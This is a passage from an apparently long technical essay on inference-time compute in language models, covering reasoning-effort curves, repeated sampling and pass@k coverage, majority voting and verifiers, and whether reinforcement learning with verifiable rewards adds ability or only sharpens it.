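In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped several models that work with images and text after every reasoning step and made them answer. One model, MM-Eureka, scored 67.9% on the mathematics test MathVista with no reasoning and 72.8% with its full reasoning. If it had always stopped at the first point where its answer was right, it would have scored 82.4%. Across models and tests, the average gain from perfect stopping was nearly 10 points. This is an upper limit, since nobody can stop at the first right answer without knowing the answer, and the procedure gives credit for lucky guesses along the way. But it shows that accuracy can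 stay nearly flat with more reasoning even when a model goes from right to wrong on many questions, because it goes on to solve others.

Results from newer models mostly show small losses at the highest settings. The technology site All Things How lists these scores for Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Effort | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43.0% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |

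The drop at the end is small enough to be chance, but the maximum setting clearly brought no gain. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning about real and invented facts, gives firmer evidence of a drop for gpt-oss-20b. The model's accuracy on real facts rose by 3.5 points from low to medium effort, then fell by about 1.6 points at high effort, which chance can't easily explain. OpenAI also reports a few declines for this model, such as from 42.6% to 38.0% on a simulated airline help desk.

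Anthropic's advice for Claude Opus 5, a newer model with the same five settings, is consistent with this. Its *Migration guide* recommends testing the maximum setting where capability matters more than cost, but warns of diminishing returns. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, the company recommends using the low and medium settings broadly.

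### From one curve to a trend

A single model's curve measures how much that model gains from more thinking. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high adds 42 points on the 2025 AIME with no change in its parameters. If a chart plots only the high-effort score by release date, all 42 points become part of that release's apparent progress. The same problem affects Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks. It scored 65 at its maximum setting, where it generated 275 million tokens (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The median for comparable models was 72.8 million, and we can't tell from the score at the maximum setting how well Fable 5.2 would do with that many.

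The curve alone can't show whether a model is on trend. The lowest dot on the o1 chart is at about 20%, and GPT-4o scored 12% on the AIME. If that dot represents about as many tokens as GPT-4o used, o1 was only 8 points ahead at the same token count. If it represents a tenth as many, the line puts o1 at 50% at GPT-4o's token count, a lead of 38 points. Readers can't tell from the published chart which is true, because OpenAI removed the numbers needed to check.

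Even with those numbers, establishing a trend would require curves from several earlier models on the same axis. AISI has begun to measure such curves by testing successive models at several token budgets. Ruiloba Portilla made a rougher comparison, averaging top scores as before but grouping models by the half-year of their release. Later groups scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores peaked at a higher token count. The gain from each additional token did not consistently rise or fall over time. However, each group's curve combines results from different models, so its slope partly reflects which models happened to write long answers.

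## How repeated sampling turns compute into correct answers

One way to use more compute on a question is to have a model write a longer chain of thought. Another, which needs no special training, is to ask an ordinary model the same question many times and keep one of the answers. Separate attempts often end in different answers because the system draws tokens at random. This makes repeated sampling the natural baseline for a reasoning model. If o1 writes eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o, a fair comparison gives GPT-4o eight attempts, and only o1's lead over that baseline counts as a gain from reasoning training.

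### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a problem is right. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as coverage or pass@k, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, coverage is about 45% after 30 attempts, 87% after 100, and 99.8% after 300. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, coverage passes 50% after roughly 0.7/p attempts, or about 35 in this example.

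It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent for one model with fixed settings. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared five separate sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A problem's success rate barely changed from one session to the next.

### Why the average rises slowly

For any one problem, coverage climbs quickly once it starts to climb. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, whatever the value of p, as long as p is small. A benchmark score rises much more slowly because its problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that a benchmark has four groups of problems, all the same size, which a model solves once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts:

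| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

From ten attempts onward, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points because it makes roughly one more group of problems likely to be solved. The average curve is close to log-linear, although no single problem's curve is.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems, where the individual curves followed the fast formula and the average followed a slow one. They also proved that the slow curve, in which −log(coverage) shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large, occurs if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. A small b means that many problems have success rates close to zero, so the average improves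 slowly.

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted a curve of this kind to published results on mathematics and programming and found exponents of around 0.35. At that rate, it takes about seven times as many attempts to halve the share of solvable problems that remain unsolved.

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the pattern on arithmetic problems with an adjustable number of steps. The overall score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, and the extra attempts helped most on the shorter problems. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If a language model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves an m-step problem with probability 0.8^m per attempt, so ten times as many attempts let it solve problems about ten steps longer, however long the problems already were.

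Extrapolating these curves is risky. A problem that a model fails 100 times in a row may have a success rate of one in a thousand or of zero. A thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of solving it in the first case and no chance in the second. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* argues that growth in coverage at large k depends almost entirely on such problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem cannot determine coverage for more than n attempts without further assumptions, even on a benchmark with unlimited problems.

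 *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes that forecasters use most of their attempts on the hardest problems.

### Up to 10,000 attempts at each problem

The best-known measurements come from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They ran two Llama 3 models 10,000 times on each problem in four sets: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, they had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each issue 250 times.

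To estimate coverage at a smaller k, they counted the correct answers C among all N attempts and calculated how often a random selection of k would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 53%. The researchers then averaged over problems.

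Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five sets, often close to log-linearly and over as many as four orders of magnitude. On MATH, the smaller Llama model went from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Much weaker models gained too, with Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) going from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

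Models from the same family had coverage curves with similar slopes when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the curves were shifted left or right. A better model in the family, like Model B in the earlier example, reached each score with a constant fraction of the attempts a weaker one needed.

On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%. However, the 56% figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify successful attempts, and a developer with a new bug would rarely have tests for its fix. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, although removing those issues barely changed the results.

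The 56% was not cheap either. At 0.72 cents an attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per issue, about ten times the price of one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence for a saving comes from a smaller comparison in which all three models used the same software tools:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
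| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Whether a small model with many attempts beats a large one with few depends on the task. When both used the same number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on both sets of word problems and on formal proofs. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

### Picking the right answer

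Coverage becomes accuracy only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker does this almost perfectly for formal proofs. The checker also saves compute, because the system can stop at the first answer that passes. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.02 and the limit is 100 attempts, stopping early reduces the average from 100 attempts to about 43. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies a method that uses this saving by dropping each problem once it is solved and moving the remaining budget to the others.

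Without a checker, a system can choose the most common answer by majority vote, or the answer scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tried both, and also a vote weighted by the scores. As the number of attempts on MATH rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage for the smaller Llama model rose by more than 15 points, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods plateau at several hundred attempts according to the paper's abstract, and at about 100 according to its main text.

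The accuracy of voting levels off because more attempts only make the most common answer easier to identify. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers 12 in 30% of attempts, 15 in 40%, and many different numbers in the rest. Ten attempts give 97% coverage. But 12 wins a vote of 100 attempts only about 10% of the time, which is less accurate than a single attempt, and it almost never wins a vote of 1,000.

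If the wrong answers are scattered enough, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. In Bay and Yearick's data on 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right in about 27% of single attempts, and voting raised this to 45%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting solved were ones the model usually got wrong. Voting had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88% at 256. The gap between 88% and 45% is the 43% of problems where at least one attempt was correct but the vote did not pick it.

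A better scorer could recover some of these answers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on the school word problems, and over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. Most of the correct answers were therefore not lucky guesses, and a scorer that could check the reasoning could use that to identify them. Automatic tests also make errors. For 35 of the 122 problems in the programming set, the tests rejected at least one solution that the benchmark itself lists as correct.

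### Adapting the method to the question

Drawing the same number of independent answers to every question wastes compute on the easy ones. Snell and colleagues measured how much compute a system could save by choosing a method based on each question's difficulty. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics problems, which they divided into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. They trained a scorer to rate each step of a solution, and separately trained the model to revise its earlier answers.

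The best method depended on the question's difficulty. Beam search, which generates several possible next steps and continues from the highest-scoring ones, helped on moderately hard questions. On easy questions it did worse as the budget grew, apparently because it found steps that scored well without being right. Easy questions gained most from a single sequence of revisions, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. No search method made much progress on the hardest questions.

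By choosing the best method for each difficulty level, the researchers could roughly match ordinary sampling with a scorer while using as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 answers instead of 64. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers to each question and didn't count the compute this took. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute to keep the saving.

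The same issue affects their comparison with the model about 14 times as large, because they sorted questions into levels using the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best method also depends on the model and the scorer, and reported that a 1-billion-parameter model with extra inference could beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a similar set of problems. By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the small model can write 405 times as many tokens with the same compute, excluding the scorer's compute.

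### Self-correction at equal token cost

Many techniques have an ordinary model criticise its answer, reflect on mistakes or debate with copies of itself. They also make the model write more, so a gain over one short answer may come from the extra tokens. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, controlled for this by comparing each technique with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens. The experiment tested seven techniques on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

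No technique was significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the technique was significantly worse. Only two of those ten remain significant after a stricter correction for testing all 36 at once. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own work. On the harder benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with a single chain of thought, which averaged 543 tokens. Three rounds of criticism and revision used 2,627 tokens and also scored 66.7%, while voting with that many tokens scored 73.0%.

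Mirzaei also had each model choose the best of eight answers, then took a vote over the same eight. For the 3-billion-parameter model on the harder benchmark, the model's choice was right 52.0% of the time and the vote 69.3%. At 7 billion parameters the difference was one or two points, which could be chance. The larger model mostly closed the gap by agreeing with the vote more often. When its choice differed from the vote and one of them was right, the vote was still usually the right one.

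The experiment is biased towards voting because its 1,024-token limit cut off some long solutions. This hurts a method with one final answer more than a vote, which needs only some attempts to finish. Counting only the 109 harder questions that every method answered moves the 7-billion-parameter model's own choice from 2.4 points behind voting at equal compute to 2.7 points ahead, though these were probably the easier questions in the harder set.

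None of these models had reasoning training. Snell and colleagues did train their model to revise its answers, and found that a sequence of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones while revising, so it needed a vote or scorer to recover them. A model trained to check its work might therefore still use tokens better than repeated sampling does, even though untrained self-correction gives poor results. Head-to-head tests with reasoning models measure this directly.

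### Making the costs equal

A fair test counts every token that each method generates, including hidden reasoning, criticism and failed attempts. Brown and colleagues estimate the operations for k attempts at one prompt roughly as

operations ≈ F × (P + k × L)

where F is the number of operations per token, P the length of the prompt and L the average length of an answer. The prompt counts once because the attempts can share the work of reading it, although a seller may charge for it every time. F depends on the size of the model, and the price per token can stand in for it when the size is secret.

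A scorer that reads every answer adds about F′ × k × L operations, where F′ is the scorer's operations per token. A scorer as large as the model that writes the answers roughly doubles the compute. Reading can add substantial compute even without a separate scorer. When Mirzaei's models chose among eight answers, they read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token they wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 when voting. Counting the tokens they read widened the largest deficit from 14.1 points to 16.8.

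These choices can decide a comparison. In the Artificial Analysis tests, o1 wrote eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o and cost 25 times as much. For a problem that GPT-4o solves 5% of the time, the number of attempts it gets for each o1 answer, and the resulting coverage, would be:

| What the comparison holds equal | GPT-4o attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 8 | 34% |
| Price | 25 | 72% |
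| Tokens written and read, with a scorer of GPT-4o's size | 4 | 19% |

The result also depends on how the final answer is chosen. On a question with four options, blind guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten attempts, so coverage alone is a weak measure of performance on a multiple-choice test. Unless a real system would have a reliable checker, the fair comparison is between a reasoning model's single answer and the one answer that a vote or a scorer selects from the repeated samples.

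## Reasoning models against repeated sampling at equal cost

OpenAI's announcement of o1 contains an early comparison of this kind, although the company did not present it as one. For two tests, OpenAI listed each model's accuracy with a single answer and with a majority vote over 64 answers:

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
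|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the AIME, voting raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, but it was still 61 points below o1's score with a single answer. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points, leaving it 21 points below o1's.

How the two budgets compare depends on how much o1 wrote. Artificial Analysis found that o1 used eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o and cost 25 times as much. If those ratios held on the AIME, the 64 GPT-4o answers used eight times as many tokens as one o1 answer and cost about two and a half times as much. But if o1 wrote more than about 20 times as many tokens per answer as GPT-4o, which is possible at its maximum setting, the 64 answers cost less than the one o1 answer. Even then, adding more GPT-4o answers to the vote would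 probably have made little difference, since in Bay and Yearick's data the results of voting had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts.

GPT-4o answered AIME problems correctly too rarely for voting to help much. OpenAI did not report how often at least one of the 64 answers was right, so its figures don't show what GPT-4o could have scored with a verifier.

Reasoning models can also benefit from repeated sampling. Voting added 9 points to o1's AIME score, more than it added to GPT-4o's, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scorer raised o1's score to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could make 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when the system used tests and a scorer to choose which programs to submit, and would have averaged 156 if the choice had been random.

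### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

A more controlled comparison is between a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and the same model after reasoning training, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Size and pre-training are then the same on both sides. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six sets of mathematics problems and ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics with images.

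Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained versions of each model the same prompt, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt in most of the tests. They drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem and measured coverage. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

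An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a base model solves half the problems in a test on 20% of attempts and the other half on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the base model | 10.5% | 45.5% | 73.7% |
| Coverage of the trained model | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is almost four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 11 attempts. Yue and colleagues think RLVR has roughly this effect. RLVR can only reward answers the model already produces, so it makes common successful approaches more likely and rare ones less likely. Other researchers call this "sharpening".

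The problems each model solved fit this account. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at several stages. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 is easier:

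| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, when coverage had hardly changed. Coverage fell mainly in later training. The paper's claim that base models consistently outperform trained models at large numbers of attempts is too strong for these results. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models had slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did on Omni-MATH.

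The run was also small, with about 460,000 attempts over 450 steps (128 problems per step and eight attempts at each). That is less than a tenth of the roughly five million attempts DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A longer run might reduce coverage further, or it might eventually produce new solutions.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on R1's written reasoning, had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. It could have gained new abilities from R1, a source that a model trained only on its own attempts lacks.

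### Lucky answers

Coverage counts a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. This matters on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would find the right answer to about 64% of the problems. Language models don't guess evenly, but some of a base model's coverage at that many attempts could be luck.

To check whether models were reaching correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because a model sometimes answered them correctly without reasoning. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model to four of six. On school word problems, the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The AIME samples are too small to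 settle much. Programming gives better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models caught up there too.

Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that coverage is the wrong measure. They count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

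They also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. In a large group, the average scores are

sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

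where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If q is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, sound attempts average about +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

This result explains why q can rise on problems where the model sometimes reasons well. It doesn't show that training can raise q from zero, because there would be no sound attempt to reward. The experiment also relies on a judge distilled from a reasoning model, which may give higher scores to the complete, orderly solutions that reasoning models write. Lucky answers are also a weak explanation for what Yue and colleagues found in programming.

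### Whether training adds ability

Other experiments found that coverage can grow. In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, although coverage fell on some other tasks. Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* suggests earlier runs covered too narrow a range of problems and stopped before the models could explore. The starting model had already learned from R1's reasoning, so the experiment did not test reinforcement learning on an untouched base model.

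By 2026, much of the research was about the conditions under which coverage grows. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, including problems from a test unlike the training set. But as training continued, the model failed more and more of the other problems it had been able to solve.

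Some of these apparent gains would have occurred without training. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A second experiment in the paper avoids this issue by comparing coverage on whole benchmarks. Training only on the hardest problems, which had no successes in eight attempts, raised coverage at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

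The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports sharpening when a model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pre-training checkpoint, accuracy rose at both one attempt and 32. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model has less to discover if it has already seen the solutions. But Yue and colleagues also trained their mathematics models directly from base models, and coverage still fell. The results may differ partly because 32 attempts are too few to reveal a loss that appears only at 100 or more.

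Two other papers support the narrower view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already produces, and that higher coverage requires exploration from outside. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

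*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 points on one attempt but lowered its coverage at 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper presents this as evidence that RLVR finds essentially no new solutions. However, the drop in coverage may be only one problem, since 0.667 and 0.633 are what solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30 would give.

These experiments suggest that short training runs on small open models mainly sharpen existing abilities, and that longer or better-targeted runs can add some new ones. None of the experiments tested a leading commercial model before and after its reasoning training, so they can't show how much of o1's lead came from sharpening and how much from new abilities.

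Sharpening is still a gain at fixed inference compute. Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50% per attempt. The untrained model could already solve the problem, but it would need about 35 attempts and a verifier to match the trained model's single-attempt success rate. The dispute over new ability is therefore mainly about the limits of what a reasoning model can solve, and less about whether it uses a small compute budget well.

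### Conventional models with a perfect verifier

Balachandran and colleagues gave conventional models many calls per problem and a perfect verifier, which always picks a correct answer if any call produces one. On some tasks, this brought conventional models close to the average score of the most advanced reasoning models, but on others a large gap remained even after very many calls. The reasoning models also improved substantially with a perfect verifier.

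The test favored conventional models because it compared their best attempt with a reasoning model's average attempt. Any remaining gap is therefore good evidence that reasoning training has an effect that sampling at that scale does not reproduce. The cases where the gap closed are less informative about real use, because picking the best attempt with a perfect verifier requires already having the answer.

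### Eight direct attempts against one reasoned attempt

Programming is a more realistic case, because a programmer often has a few example tests but not a complete set. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B: "Thinking", which reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct", which does not. Both have the same architecture and size, so each token takes about the same computation.

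They tested both on two sets of short programming tasks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and on LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest problems. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens. The system ran the candidate programs on the visible tests and, among those that passed, chose the one to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. Separate hidden tests then decided whether that program was correct. The researchers also measured the energy used per task, in joules (J):

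| Version and attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 1 | 77.9% (243 J) | 87.9% (700 J) | 43.8% (1,707 J) |
| Instruct, 8 | 79.3% (866 J) | 89.9% (2,301 J) | 53.0% (4,317 J) |
| Instruct, 50 | 79.6% (2,454 J) | 90.2% (5,099 J) | 52.6% (11,156 J) |
| Thinking, 1 | 79.5% (2,008 J) | 91.2% (1,389 J) | 51.7% (3,899 J) |
| Thinking, 8 | 80.9% (4,899 J) | 92.9% (3,972 J) | 62.2% (13,670 J) |

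On MBPP+, eight direct attempts were nearly as accurate as one reasoned attempt and used less than half the energy. On HumanEval+, one reasoned attempt was more accurate and used less energy. On LiveCodeBench, the direct attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used about 11% more energy. Each accuracy difference is only one to three problems, too few to show clearly which approach is more accurate.

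The difference is much clearer at larger budgets. On LiveCodeBench, going from 8 to 50 attempts did not improve the Instruct version's score. Eight attempts by the Thinking version used about a fifth more energy than 50 by the Instruct version and scored almost 10 points higher. On HumanEval+, eight attempts by the Thinking version beat 50 by the Instruct version and used less energy. Sampling from the Thinking version, the reasoning model, was therefore the best use of a large budget.

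Much of this advantage came from choosing the right program. At 50 attempts on LiveCodeBench, the Thinking version's selected answers were 12 points more accurate than the Instruct version's. But the paper's figures imply that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, was about 68% for the Thinking version and 65% for the Instruct version, a difference of only 3 points. The visible tests were much better at picking out the Thinking version's correct programs.

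The energy figures depend on the hardware. Eight direct attempts used only 2.5 to 3.6 times as much energy as one because a graphics processor can work on several attempts at once and read the model's parameters from memory only once for all of them. A seller that charges by the token would charge about eight times as much for the output text, so repeated sampling would look worse in dollars than it does in energy.

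How well repeated sampling works also depends on the quality of the tests. In a separate experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.9% accuracy with 50 attempts when the system could use some of the benchmark's tests. Accuracy was 53.5% when the model had to write its own. Many wrong programs gave the same results as right ones on the model's tests, so a better selection rule could not have separated them.

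### When the higher price is worth paying

Zellinger and Thomson measured costs in dollars on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH. They compared three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B) with three non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

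To decide whether the accuracy is worth the price, they put a dollar value on each mistake. If waiting time doesn't matter, the more expensive model is the better choice when

cost of a mistake > extra price per question / reduction in error rate

For example, if a reasoning model costs 2 cents more per question and cuts the error rate by 10 percentage points, it saves money once a mistake costs more than 20 cents, the break-even point. The paper's results section gives an average break-even point of 20 cents, while its abstract and conclusion give 1 cent. Both are low compared with the cost of most human work. When waiting also has a price, the break-even point rises to $10 or more.

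Each model gave only one answer, so the comparison was not at equal cost. The price difference would have paid for 10 to 100 attempts by a non-reasoning model. Zellinger and Thomson reject the common assumption that a model with 50% accuracy needs two attempts on average to get a right answer. The model might always solve half the questions and never solve the others, so more attempts wouldn't help. The questions also came from the public training portion of MATH, so any of the models may have been trained on them or similar ones.

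### Skipping the thinking, and sampling against agents

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a reasoning model skip its chain of thought by starting its answer with a short, ready-made passage of "thinking". With a limit of about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of 2023 competition problems this way, compared with 28.9% when it thought as usual. Several short answers generated in parallel could also match long thinking in much less time. The experiment shows that long thinking is a poor use of a very small token budget. Because the model had reasoning training in both conditions, the experiment can't show how a model without reasoning training would do with the same tokens.

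*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared repeated sampling with an agent that writes code, runs it, reads the results and tries again. The study used 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all newer than the models, and allowed up to $2 per problem. The site's judge decided whether any submission was right, which gave both methods a nearly perfect verifier. Repeated sampling solved more problems than one long agent run at every budget. It also solved more than three shorter agent runs that split the same budget.

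Dong and Shigida derive a rule for choosing between methods on a single problem. If a method succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars per attempt, the best one to repeat under a large fixed budget has the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a quick method succeeds 30% of the time and costs 5 cents per attempt, while a thorough one succeeds 80% of the time and costs 30 cents. Under the rule, the quick method scores 7.1 and the thorough one 5.4. Six quick attempts also cost 30 cents, and at least one succeeds 88% of the time. The rule could also compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, but only when there is a way to recognise a right answer and the attempts are independent.

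The agent did badly partly because its costs grew faster than its number of calls. Each new call had to include more of the earlier work, and on one problem the researchers studied closely, total cost rose roughly with the square of the number of calls. They tested only one agent program, SWE-agent, on self-contained problems. An agent has a clearer advantage in a large software project, where it has to find and edit files. The models in the study included o3, so the results concern how to use a reasoning model after training and don't measure what the training added.

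### The effect of verifiers and difficulty

The head-to-head results depend on how the system chooses an answer and on how often the non-reasoning model is right to begin with:

| How the system chooses | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | GPQA Diamond: 64 votes close a fifth of GPT-4o's gap to one o1 answer | AIME: 64 votes close a sixteenth of the gap |
| Visible tests | MBPP+ and HumanEval+: eight direct attempts come within about a point of one reasoned attempt | LiveCodeBench: close at small budgets, with reasoning well ahead at larger ones |
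| Perfect verifier | MATH500: base and trained models have nearly equal coverage at 256 attempts | Omni-MATH: the base model has higher coverage, especially after long training |

Reasoning models have an advantage on harder problems when the system chooses an answer by vote, because the right answer is rarely the most common one among the base model's samples. With a perfect verifier, the base model can have the advantage, because it needs only one correct sample. Researchers studying similar models can therefore disagree about whether repeated sampling catches up with reasoning. The voting results are more relevant to most uses of a chatbot, while the verifier results are more relevant to formal proofs and well-tested code.

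None of these studies compares leading reasoning and non-reasoning models at equal cost. OpenAI used its best models at the time, but did not publish their token counts or GPT-4o's coverage. Galanti and colleagues measured cost carefully, but on a model that activates only about 3 billion parameters per token. Yue and colleagues matched the number of attempts and the maximum length, but not the number of tokens generated. Zellinger and Thomson used strong commercial models and recorded their costs, but did not give the cheaper ones repeated attempts.

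Such an experiment would set several budgets, give each model as many attempts as each budget allows, and report both coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers. Researchers have sampled GPT-4o heavily on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but they did not compare it with a reasoning model at the same budget either.

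## Score and cost per task on ARC-AGI, 2024 to 2026

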